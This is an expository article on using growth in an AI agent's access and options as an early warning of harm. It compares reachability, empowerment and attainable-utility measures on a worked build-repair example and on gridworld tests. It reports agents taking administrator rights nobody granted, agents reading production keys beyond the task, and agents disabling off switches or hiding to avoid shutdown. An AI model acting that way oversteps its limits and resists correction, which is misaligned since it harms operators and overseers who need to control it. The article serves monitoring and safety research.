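# Growth in an AI Agent's Access and Options as an Early Warning Sign

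## What it means for an agent's options to grow

Organisations control what happens on their computers by granting specific access, such as an account on one machine, the right to read one database, or a key to an outside service. An AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with little supervision, starts with some access and sometimes ends with more. It may come across a password in a file, find that one machine connects to another, or ask for an extra tool and get it. If agents that do damage usually gain extra access first, operators could treat a rise in access as an early warning and act before the damage occurs. The warning's usefulness depends on whether anyone can measure the rise from the record of the agent's actions, and on how often the same rise occurs in harmless work.

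### Agents, tool calls and trajectories

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's database. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools and leaves it some discretion over how to act. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent more briefly as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Each request in that loop is a tool call. The model writes the request, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to choose its next request.

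The ordered record of all this is a trajectory. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) writes the trajectory after t interactions as

τₜ = ((a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ))

where aᵢ is the action at step i and oᵢ is the observation that came back. The agent draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the task x and on everything so far: aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | x, τₜ). So a password that the agent saw at step 5 can shape what it does at step 50, even if nothing in between refers to it.

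Developers also call this record a transcript or a trace, and often include more in it. In OpenAI's *Trace grading*, for instance, the trace includes the model's reasoning steps as well as its tool calls. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database has no reservation. This distinction also matters for access, because a transcript can show that an agent read a key without showing whether the key still works.

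### Access now and access within reach

A permission is a rule that lets a particular account perform a particular operation, such as reading one file. A credential is a password, token or key that proves its holder may use a system. Many credentials work for anyone who has them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets the internet standard for one common kind, the bearer token. An agent that reads such a token in a file therefore immediately gains new access, whether or not anyone intended it.

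Access can also be indirect. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, give the case of Alice, who has permission to read a file, and Bob, who does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob can learn what is in the file all the same. They call what Bob has "authority", the effects he can cause or obtain either directly or through others. An agent that cannot open a database but can put questions to a second agent that can is in Bob's position. (The word is a trap for readers of this literature. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, use "authority" for the scope of what someone *may* access and do.)

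An agent's held access is what it can do now with the credentials, network routes and tools it already has. Its latent access is what it could come to hold by taking further steps. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues make nearly the same distinction for AI systems in general. A system's "contextual capabilities" are what it could do in its present surroundings, and its "reachable capabilities" also include what it could do after gaining more resources. For example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web can reach a calculator. They distinguish both from "absolute capabilities", which are what the system could do given any resources at all, and which stay the same when an agent's access grows during a run.

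Latent access is harder to know than held access. According to Miller and Shapiro, whether Bob has a permission today depends only on current permissions, but whether he ever gets it depends on the behavior of every program that might pass it to him. An analyst can generally answer the second question only with "no" or "maybe". *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions that separate current bounds from eventual ones.

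The option set is everything the agent could bring about from its current position within a stated number of steps, and it includes both kinds of access. An expansion is an increase in the option set from one point in a trajectory to a later one. The number of steps matters a good deal.

### A build repair

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a failing software test. The agent starts with access to two systems, a repository that holds the code and a build server that assembles the code and runs the tests. The test needs a staging database, which is a copy that engineers keep for testing. The agent can read the build settings, which contain a token that gives access to this database. So far, the agent has gained only the access the job requires.

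The agent starts without administrator rights on the build server. Those rights give access to the secrets store, where the company keeps its keys, including one to the production database its customers depend on. The test requires neither the store nor the database.

The table counts systems at each point in the run. A "move" is an action that opens access to something new: reading the token, taking administrator rights, or reading the key. The counts assume that the agent can take administrator rights. If it can't, the store and the production database do not count as latent access.

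| Point in the run | Held access | Option set within one more move | Option set within two more moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| After reading the token | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| After taking administrator rights | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| After reading the key | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Held access grows from two systems to three and then, over two further moves, to five. An observer who counts everything within two moves gets five throughout and sees no expansion. That count is a fair measure of how exposed the company was before the agent did anything, but it gives no warning of anything the agent does. Latent access falls from three systems to none, because each move turns some of it into held access. Latent access can also rise without any act by the agent. If an engineer puts a key to the payroll system into the secrets store halfway through the run, one more system comes within reach.

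Counting systems is crude. Administrator rights also let the agent change how every build runs, on a server it could already use, and the count misses this entirely. It does at least bring out the difference between the staging database and the last two systems. The part of an expansion that the task neither needs nor authorises is the excess expansion, and here it comes to two systems out of three. (Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, has "capability creep" for much the same thing.)

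The later moves in the example are realistic. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, by the security company Irregular, describes experiments the company ran in which agents doing routine office tasks gained administrator access that nobody had given them. Several real intrusions by agents also came to light in 2026.

### Access, use, authorisation and harm

An agent that had the key did not necessarily break in, though the two claims are easily confused. At least four different facts are involved, and any of them can be true without most of the others.

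An agent has access to a resource if an attempt to use it would succeed. Once the agent has read the key to the production database, it has access to that database, even if it never connects. Using the access normally leaves its own trace, such as a connection or a query.

Authorisation depends on what people have allowed. Zhou and Zhang describe a task grant as the part of a user's authority that the user delegates to the agent under stated conditions, and an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. Neither changes when the agent finds a token. Authorisation is unclear even for the staging database. The test needs the database, but the person who assigned the repair may never have thought about whether the agent could pick up a token and use it. An agent is usually authorised to use what its task needs, but a careful measure has to allow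 for exceptions.

Harm is loss or damage to somebody, such as leaked records, deleted data or a service that stops working. An agent might read one row of the production database without authorisation and harm no one. It might also cause harm using access it was authorised to have from the start, for example by deleting the repository.

Experimenters have begun to record what an agent attempts separately from what it is allowed to do. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) splits the success of an attack on an agent into whether the model attempts a harmful action, whether the agent's authorisation software allows it, and what happens next. A single success rate would not show whether the model had become more willing or the software more permissive. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) also distinguishes an agent's attempts from what its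 environment allowed.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guidance, defines an incident broadly enough to include an imminent threat to information. One example is an attacker who obtains administrative credentials at a software provider, putting its customers' data at risk. By that definition, an agent that takes administrator rights without authorisation has already caused an incident. The definition is sensible for deciding when to call the response team, but using it to judge a warning sign would be circular, because the sign and the thing it warns of would be the same event. The test has to be whether gains in access come before damage.

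### The case for the warning sign

A precursor is a measurable event that tends to come before a harm, and early enough to act on. The claim that growth in access is a precursor rests on four premises:

1. Serious harm usually needs access that the agent did not start with.
2. The agent gains that access some useful time before the harm.
3. An observer can measure the gain from records.
4. Such gains are rarer in harmless runs than in harmful ones.

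All four have to hold, at least roughly. They fail for different reasons.

If an agent starts with enough access to do serious damage, its options may not grow before it does harm. Miller and Shapiro complained that ordinary operating systems run a game of Solitaire with all of its user's authority, so the game could read the user's email without breaking any rule. An agent that someone launches from their own account can be in the same position. Harm can also come from combining steps that the agent was permitted to take individually, which Chu considers a distinctive feature of attacks on agents. Operators have some control over whether an agent must gain access before it can do harm. The less access it starts with, the more kinds of harm require additional access, so a company that grants access sparingly also makes this kind of monitoring more informative.

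The lead time between a gain and the harm that follows has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the gain and stop the agent. An agent can read a key in one tool call and delete a database in the next, which may leave a few seconds. No human reviewer works that fast, though an automatic block might. NIST's 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, since superseded, separates precursors, which are signs that an incident may happen in future, from indicators, which are signs that one may have happened or be happening now. It states that most attacks have no detectable precursors "from the target's perspective". That point was mainly about outside attackers, who can prepare on machines the target never sees. A company that runs its own agent can keep a record from the first step, but the guide's claim still seems about right for an agent that arrives from somebody else's network.

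Measurement fails when the records lack the necessary information. A trajectory may contain a token without showing what the token gives access to. Evidence may also be split across records. In the 2012 guide's example, a firewall log holds a network address while an application log holds the username. The guide also notes that a sensor can detect an attack but not whether it succeeded. Sometimes the related events are weeks apart. Chu describes attacks that plant something in an agent's memory in one session and exploit it in another, so neither session's record shows both events.

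Two papers propose concrete measures. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) suggests "authority-time", the elevated authority an agent holds, added up over the length of a task, so that administrator rights for an hour count for more than the same rights for a minute. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* scores each action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions, including changes to stored data, access to secrets, and effects that persist after the operation. It takes the highest score on each dimension over the whole trajectory and penalises only what exceeds a reviewed estimate of what the task requires. These scores measure what the agent's actions involved. Authority-time comes closer to capturing access the agent has gained but not yet used, such as a key it has read, which is probably more valuable for early warning.

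An agent's access may grow in the course of ordinary work. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when a user delegates authority to it, and that the agent may learn which resources it needs only after seeing intermediate results. In the build repair, for example, the agent cannot do its job without the staging token. Access can also accumulate through approvals. *When Consent Outlives Context* gave agents harmless task histories of up to 64 past authorisations and found that these histories enlarged the authority the agents could reuse later, because the software around the model turned earlier approvals into standing rules. And if theorists are right that most goals favour keeping options open, a gain in access would be weak evidence of which goals an agent has.

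A sign can also occur at a lower rate in harmless runs and yet appear mostly in them, because there are so many more harmless runs. If one run in ten thousand is harmful, a sign that is a hundred times more common in harmful runs than in harmless ones will appear in about a hundred harmless runs for each harmful one. Watching only for excess expansion should improve that ratio, because it would ignore the staging token and flag the administrator rights, provided someone can tell during the run which access the task needs.

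## Counting what an agent can reach: reachability and empowerment

The obvious way to measure an option set is to count the options in it, which requires a model of the world the agent acts in. The usual model lists the possible states of the world, the actions the agent can take, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. Adding rewards makes this a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In the build repair, a state would describe the contents of the repository, the build server and the databases, along with the credentials the agent has read.

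### Reachability

A state y is reachable from a state x if some sequence of actions leads from x to y. Planning researchers have long used this idea to simplify problems. *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes*, for example, describes algorithms that estimate which states an agent can reach from a known starting state, so that a planner can ignore the rest.

A yes-or-no answer is too coarse when actions sometimes fail or when delay matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of y from x as a number between 0 and 1:

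R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

Here π is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and N is the number of steps that policy takes to get from x to y. E is the average over chance, and the maximum picks out the best policy. Each step multiplies the score by the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, a state the agent is certain to reach in two steps scores 0.81, and a state it can never reach scores 0. If γ is 1, delay does not lower the score, and R is the probability that the agent ever gets to y under the best policy.

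An analyst can compute R by working backward from the target, which scores 1. For any other state, the analyst finds the expected score of the next state under each action, takes the highest, and multiplies it by γ.

### Why an unlimited option set never grows

With unlimited steps, the option set cannot expand. Suppose an agent starts at x and later arrives at y, from which it can reach z. It could already reach z from x by going through y, so everything it can reach later was within reach at the start. In the build repair, the count with unlimited steps stays at five systems throughout, as the two-move count did.

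Chance changes this a little, because luck can raise a state's reachability in a particular run. Suppose the agent gets a single attempt at taking administrator rights, which works one time in ten. The production database then has a reachability of 0.1, which rises to 1 if the attempt works and falls to 0 if it doesn't, so the average is still 0.1. When γ is 1, no policy can raise reachability on average, because the score at x is already the average for the best available action. The set of states that have any chance of being reached never grows.

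The same holds for other people's actions, such as the engineer adding a payroll key to the secrets store. A model that included the engineer would have given payroll some probability from the start. If the model leaves the engineer out, the analyst has to redraw it, and that change produces the growth.

A fixed deadline does not help either. If an agent has ten steps in total and has used four, anything it can reach in the remaining six it could have reached in the original ten. A step limit shows growth only if the window moves with the agent, so that it always covers, say, the next ten steps.

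### Four ways to make growth visible

A moving window measures what the agent could do soon. In the build repair, the one-move count rises when the agent takes administrator rights, which gives useful warning one move before it holds the production key. The window's length has to be chosen, and two moves were already too many to show any growth. A sensible length would probably match something real, such as the number of tool calls an agent makes before a reviewer could step in. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, point out that only features inside the window affect the result. In a uniform grid, the score grows slowly as the window lengthens, but it jumps when the window includes an object the agent can move.

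Discounting measures how near things are, without a sharp cut-off. In the build repair, we can treat access to each of the five systems as a target and add up their reachability, counting each move as a step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total is 4.61 at the start, 4.71 after the agent reads the staging token, 4.90 after it takes administrator rights and 5 after it reads the production key. With γ = 0.5, the totals at the same points are 3.25, 3.75, 4.5 and 5. The order of the scores is the same, but the size of the rise depends heavily on γ, which nobody has a principled way to set.

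A measure that limits the agent's skill or knowledge shows what this particular agent could do, whereas R assumes the best possible policy, even if nobody could find it. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives the example of a lottery. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a player has the power to win. The paper therefore also considers the best policy the agent knows about. In its worked example, an agent can reach five end states, but two of them each require one particular action out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰. By trying actions at random, the agent soon learns to reach the other three but will almost certainly never find these two. Its power by this measure grows as it learns, even though its environment stays the same.

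An agent that can type any string could, in principle, log in to the production database with its first action, by happening to type the right key. A measure that assumes the best policy therefore counts the database as reachable from the start, and reading the key doesn't change the result. To count reading a credential as a gain, an analyst has to consider only policies the agent could choose given what it knows. The counts for the build repair did this implicitly, by treating the key as something the agent had to read. The drawback of this restriction is that the analyst needs to know what the agent knows. A more capable model will also score higher than a weaker one in the same position with the same credentials.

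The remaining choice is to ignore further moves and count held access alone. This count measures what the agent has already gained and is probably the easiest to obtain from records. It leaves out latent access, so it doesn't show how exposed the company was beforehand, though access-control theory has its own methods for that. For early warning, held access and a short moving window seem the most useful of these measures, because the window rises sooner and held access requires fewer guesses.

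### Empowerment

Counting the systems an agent can reach counts a database once, however much the agent can do with it. Counting actions is also misleading, because, as Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv observe in *Empowerment* (2005), different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. In a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, they note that an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control, while an agent that can reliably bring about two distinguishable results has two options. Their measure, empowerment, counts the distinguishable results an agent can bring about and takes into account how much chance affects them.

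It rests on mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. If an outcome is equally likely to be any of N possibilities, its entropy is log₂ N, so a fair coin has one bit. The mutual information between an action A and an outcome S is the amount by which learning the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

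Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at random. If one button turns a light on and the other turns it off, the mutual information between the button pressed and the light's resulting state is one bit. If neither button is connected to anything, the mutual information is zero.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent chooses each action. An agent that always presses the same button gets zero bits, even if both buttons work. To measure what the agent *could* do, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv take the maximum over every way of choosing actions. Shannon's theory calls this maximum the channel capacity, the most information that a channel can carry. Here the channel is the world, with a sequence of n actions going in and an observation coming out at the end:

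𝔈ₙ = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

where the maximum is over all probability distributions for the sequence of actions. Two agents with the same access, knowledge and surroundings have the same empowerment, whatever each of them intends to do.

In a deterministic world, empowerment depends only on how many distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. Each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, so H(S | A) is zero and empowerment is the maximum of H(S). That maximum occurs when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely, which gives log₂ N bits for N outcomes. On an open grid where an agent can stay put or move to any of four neighbouring cells, it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells after n steps. That is 5 cells (2.32 bits) after one step and 61 cells (5.93 bits) after five.

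With a long horizon, empowerment has the same problem as unlimited reachability. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in their survey *Empowerment*, consider a maze of a hundred cells and a horizon of a hundred steps. The agent can get from any cell to any other, so every position scores log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits, and the score can no longer be used to tell good positions from bad ones. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after all-powerful beings for whom every situation is the same.

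### Whose observations, and when

Empowerment as originally defined covers only what the agent can perceive. In the 2005 experiments, the agent could push a box on the grid. When its sensor detected the box's position, five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits near it, because different pushes left the box in different places. When the sensor could not detect the box, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent could still move the box.

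This made sense for the original purpose of finding a quantity that an animal could work out from its own senses, but it is the wrong viewpoint for a company watching an agent. An agent may be able to delete backups that it cannot list, and the company loses them whether or not the agent notices the loss. The company can instead let S stand for the state of its systems and leave the rest of the formula unchanged. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) also defines its related measure over underlying states. That measure is for text environments where the older counting methods do not scale.

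*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* shows that looking only at the final state can also make empowerment depend on whether the number of steps, n, is odd or even. If two paths separate on every odd step and rejoin on every even one, an agent choosing between them has one bit of empowerment for odd n and zero for even n, so the score never converges as n increases. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) avoids this by counting whole sequences of states.

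They also let each action depend on what has happened so far. In the original, open-loop definition, the agent fixes all n actions in advance and carries them out without adjusting to the results. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios. That may be right for mazes, but it seems doubtful for agents that find credentials. If the measure restricts the agent to what it knows, a plan fixed in advance cannot include typing a token the agent hasn't read yet. A closed-loop version lets the agent read the token and then use it, so the staging database counts as reachable once the window is long enough for both steps.

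### When outcomes are uncertain

When the same action can have several outcomes, counting no longer works and someone has to find the best distribution over actions. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which improves a guess step by step:

1. Give every action (or sequence of actions) the same probability.
2. Work out how often each outcome s occurs overall, p(s).
3. For each action a, compute how far its own outcomes depart from that overall pattern: d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)], summing over outcomes.
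4. Multiply the probability of each action by 2 to the power d(a), rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1, and go back to step 2.

The average of d(a) is the current estimate of empowerment, and the analyst stops when the estimate barely changes. The procedure favours actions whose results differ markedly from those of other actions.

For example, an agent might have to choose between doing nothing and running a command that opens a connection but silently fails half the time. If it picks each option with equal probability, the connection opens a quarter of the time. Doing nothing has a d of 0.42 and the command has a d of 0.21, so the first estimate of empowerment is 0.31 bits. The algorithm then shifts weight toward doing nothing until the agent tries the command 40% of the time, which gives an empowerment of 0.32 bits. If the command always worked, empowerment would be one bit.

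This seems a reasonable score, but it depends on details that have little to do with danger. If the command prints an error message when it fails, and the message counts as part of the outcome, an observer can always tell whether the agent tried. Empowerment is then a full bit, although the connection opens no more often than before. The score also depends on the number of attempts. If the connection stays open once it opens, an agent with ten attempts and no error messages scores 0.99 bits. An agent at a command line can usually retry with little effort, so a one-step score would understate how useful an unreliable action is to it.

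Ignorance lowers empowerment in the same way as noise. Suppose a server accepts one of two passwords, and the agent knows both but not which is right. It has time for one silent attempt. As far as the agent can tell, each password has a 50% chance of working, so its empowerment is again 0.32 bits. If it then reads a note that identifies the current password, its empowerment rises to one bit, even though nothing on the server has changed. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that knowing more about the state of the world can raise average empowerment and never lowers it.

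The computation grows quickly with the number of steps. An agent with five actions has 5ⁿ sequences of length n, which is almost ten million for ten steps. One shortcut in the survey keeps only the sequences that contribute most and builds longer ones from them. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) instead samples sequences, in worlds without noise. Neither approach transfers easily to an agent that can type any command.

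Another problem is obtaining the probabilities p(s | a), because a trajectory records only the result of the action taken at each step, not what the other actions would have done. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues suggest that an agent can probe its surroundings with random actions, or that an analyst can sometimes work from observation alone if the whole state is visible. Random actions are acceptable for the robot dog in one of their experiments but not on a server connected to a customer database. There, the probabilities would have to come mostly from a description of the company's systems and of what each credential opens.

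### The build repair in bits

Suppose the agent can choose whether to make each of three independent changes in the repository and the build server. That allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 distinguishable outcomes. The staging database adds one more choice, whether to load some test data. The secrets store and the production database together add another, whether to alter a customer's record. Real systems allow far more, but small numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow. The counts include only access the agent holds and assume it has enough steps to make every change.

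| Held access | Distinguishable outcomes | Empowerment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository and build server | 8 | 3 bits | |
| With the staging database | 16 | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| With the secrets store and production database as well | 32 | 5 bits | 1 bit |

The access the job needed and the access it did not need each add one bit. Each gives the agent an independent choice between two results, which doubles the number of outcomes, and doubling a number always adds one bit to its base-2 logarithm, whether the choice concerns test data or a customer's record. An alarm set to go off at a gain of one bit would therefore go off in both cases, and an alarm with a higher threshold would go off in neither.

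Using raw counts instead of bits would not help. The staging database adds 8 outcomes and the production database adds 16, but only because the agent reached the staging database first. In the reverse order, the production database would add 8 and the staging database 16.

The formula doesn't account for the task, who owns a system, or what the system is worth to its owner. Its inventors considered this its main advantage, because anyone can apply the same measure to any agent. For a warning sign, it is a serious limitation. If someone who understands the job supplies a baseline of 4 bits, the excess expansion is one bit, but the useful information in that result comes from the baseline.

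### A thousand trivial files

Suppose the agent gains permission to delete files in a scratch folder that contains a thousand files nobody needs. In one step it can delete any one of them or none, which gives 1,001 possible outcomes, or almost 10 bits. In a thousand steps it can leave any combination of files behind, so the folder adds 1,000 bits, compared with one bit for access to the production database.

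Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this kind of mistake can be arbitrarily large. In their example, a robot chooses which of two interfaces will respond to a person who has one of four possible goals. One interface is a board of seven switches that don't affect any of the goals. At each of three steps the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8³ = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. The other interface lets the person reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the useless board, and adding more switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

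The two kinds of measure can disagree even without useless switches. One simulation compared empowerment with how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happened. It used 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, where every outcome was somebody's possible goal. The two scores were well correlated, but the same state ranked best on both in only 57.8% of environments.

An analyst could fix the scratch-folder case by treating the whole folder as one item that is either intact or not, so that it adds only one bit. This is legitimate, because any use of empowerment requires deciding which outcomes count as different. But treating a thousand temporary files as one item, and a thousand customer records as separate items, is a judgement about what matters, and it reintroduces the task-specific knowledge that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

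### One irreversible switch

An agent with 32 possible outcomes gains a command that permanently erases every system it can use. The command adds one outcome, which raises the total to 33 and empowerment from 5 bits to 5.04. This may be the most dangerous access in the example, but it produces the smallest rise. If the agent runs the command, only one outcome remains and empowerment drops to zero. A monitor that tracked only growth would register almost no change when the agent gained the command, and a reduction in options when the agent used it.

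Reachability does detect the erasure, because the agent can no longer reach the starting state. But Krakovna and colleagues show that a penalty based on returning to an earlier state has the opposite fault. With no discount for delay, the penalty is 1 − R, where R is the reachability of the earlier state, so any change that the agent can never undo gets the maximum penalty of 1. Breaking one vase gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred, and permanently deleting one temporary file gets the same penalty as erasing the production database. Their alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss of reachability over all the states that the agent could otherwise have reached, so the penalty grows as the agent closes off more of them.

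## Attainable utility: weighing options by what they are good for

Empowerment and relative reachability give every outcome the same weight, whether it involves a temporary file or a customer record. To measure attainable utility, the analyst lists several goals an agent might pursue and estimates how well the agent could achieve each from its present position. New access then counts only if it changes one of those estimates.

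### Value functions

In reinforcement learning, a designer expresses a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state the agent reaches or each action it takes. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, counting later rewards for less. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give the standard definitions. For an agent that acts as well as possible, they are:

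V*(s) = max_π E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Q*(s, a) = the same average when the agent takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards

V*(s) is the attainable utility of state s for that goal. Reachability is the special case in which the only goal is to reach one particular state.

### The penalty

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, uses these values to train cautious agents. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, started from the observation that designers often specify the wrong reward and correct it later. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken the equipment. Nobody knows in advance which goal will turn out to be the right one, so AUP encourages the robot to leave its ability to pursue a whole set of other goals roughly as it was. For an agent in state s that is considering action a, the formulas are:

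Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The sums run over the auxiliary goals, which the designer supplies. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at goal i if it took action a now and pursued only that goal afterwards. ∅ stands for doing nothing, so each difference is the change in ability that the action causes. The vertical bars make the difference positive whether the agent gains or loses ability. Scale is the agent's total ability at the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. Dividing by Scale removes the arbitrary units of reward. Otherwise, doubling every auxiliary reward would double the penalty without changing anything in the world. R is the reward for the actual task, and λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against it.

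### Gains as well as losses

Penalising gains helps designers keep the ability to correct an agent, even though they would welcome one that got better at the correct goal. Turner and colleagues imagine a robot that predicts someone will switch it off if it does nothing. If it hides in the factory, it stays on and can do better at nearly every auxiliary goal than if it were switched off. These changes are all gains, so a penalty on losses alone would be zero and the robot would hide.

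Relative reachability, in its basic form, is a penalty on losses alone:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and |S| is the number of states x in the average. If x is easier to reach now than from the baseline, the difference is negative and the formula replaces it with zero. An agent that reads the production key therefore scores zero if no state becomes harder to reach, even if many become easier to reach.

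Krakovna and colleagues point out that this is a separate design choice, because either measure can use either rule. They tested both rules on a board where the agent could disable its own off switch. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, the loss-only versions of both measures disabled the switch and the absolute versions left it alone. They also note that penalising gains can keep an agent from making changes people want.

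Gains are the useful part of the sum for a warning about access. Because the sum uses absolute values, an agent that deletes its staging credential gets the same score as one that acquires it, so an operator would do better to record gains and losses separately.

However, Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, models a designer who reveals the true goal at some random later time. He proves that the best policy until then trades off expected reward against the ability to pursue many possible goals, which he formally defines as power. Such a policy can favour collecting access, because a key that the current job does not need might be useful for a later one. Turner warns that an agent that maximises its own power may prevent people from correcting it.

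### The build repair with three goals

This example uses three auxiliary goals for the build-repair agent: editing the code, querying the staging database, and changing a production record. The attainable value of each goal is the chance that this agent, with what it knows now, would succeed within its next ten tool calls if it tried. Doing nothing leaves these chances unchanged. To keep the arithmetic short, the example treats taking administrator rights and reading the production key as one action.

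| Point in the run | Edit code | Query staging | Change production record | Total | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | |
| After reading the staging token | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 / 1.5 = 0.27 |
| After reading the production key | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.8 / 1.9 = 0.42 |

Empowerment gave one bit for each of these expansions, but AUP ranks the production key higher. The key scores more because the agent had little chance of reaching production beforehand, whereas it might well have found the staging token anyway. This order is right, but the calculation doesn't include the damage someone could do with a production record.

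The ranking also depends on the list of goals. Suppose the analyst replaces the single staging goal with three: query the staging database, load test data into it and rebuild its tables. If all three start at 0.5 and rise to 0.9, the token scores 1.2 / 2.5 = 0.48 and the key scores 0.8 / 3.7 = 0.22. If the list has no production goal, the key scores zero. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states, with weights that could come from people's feedback, and goals can be weighted in the same way. If changing a production record counts five times as much as each of the other goals, the original three goals give 0.21 for the token and 1.74 for the key. As with the scratch folder, the analyst has to judge what matters.

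Scaling also gives the same gain a smaller score when the agent can already do a lot, which is the opposite of what a monitor needs. Reading the production key scores 0.8 / 1.5 = 0.53 if the agent does it first, but 0.42 if it reads the staging token first. Dropping the scale avoids this, provided the values are already in comparable units such as probabilities.

Using goals does solve some of the problems with counting. Permission to delete a thousand scratch files changes none of the three values and scores zero. If the agent erases every system after reading the staging token, all three values fall to zero and the penalty is 1.9 / 1.9 = 1. Gaining the command to erase them still scores zero, unless one of the goals is to erase things. The penalty also detects swaps. Krakovna and colleagues observe that empowerment can stay the same when one reachable state replaces another. An agent that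 traded its staging credential for a production one might have as many options as before, but two of its three attainable values would change.

### Gridworlds and SafeLife

The first tests of AUP took place on small boards, years before agents had passwords to find. Turner and colleagues used five of them. On each, the agent could move in four directions or do nothing, for at most 20 steps. It earned 1 point for its task and lost 2 points, on a score it never saw, if it caused a particular side effect. The side effects were:

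- pushing a crate into a corner, where nobody could get it out
- bumping into a person
- disabling the off switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back to break
- stopping a pallet that was on its way to a person

Each of the 30 auxiliary goals assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the board.

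| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP without a model of the board | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
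| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Relative reachability failed twice, but Turner and colleagues attribute this to its baseline and its loss-only rule, and expect that it would pass every test with AUP's choices. Krakovna and colleagues' experiments on three boards are consistent with this, since both measures did well on all three once they compared each action with doing nothing at that moment. The team tuned the strength of each penalty separately on each board, using the score hidden from the agent, so the results show how the measures can perform when well tuned.

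The more surprising result was that random goals worked, and five were enough on the crate board. This is probably because losing one ability often means losing others. A crate stuck in a corner, for example, gets in the way of many goals, including ones nobody thought of. Strictness (λ) mattered more, and the agent never finished the level when λ was above 1.

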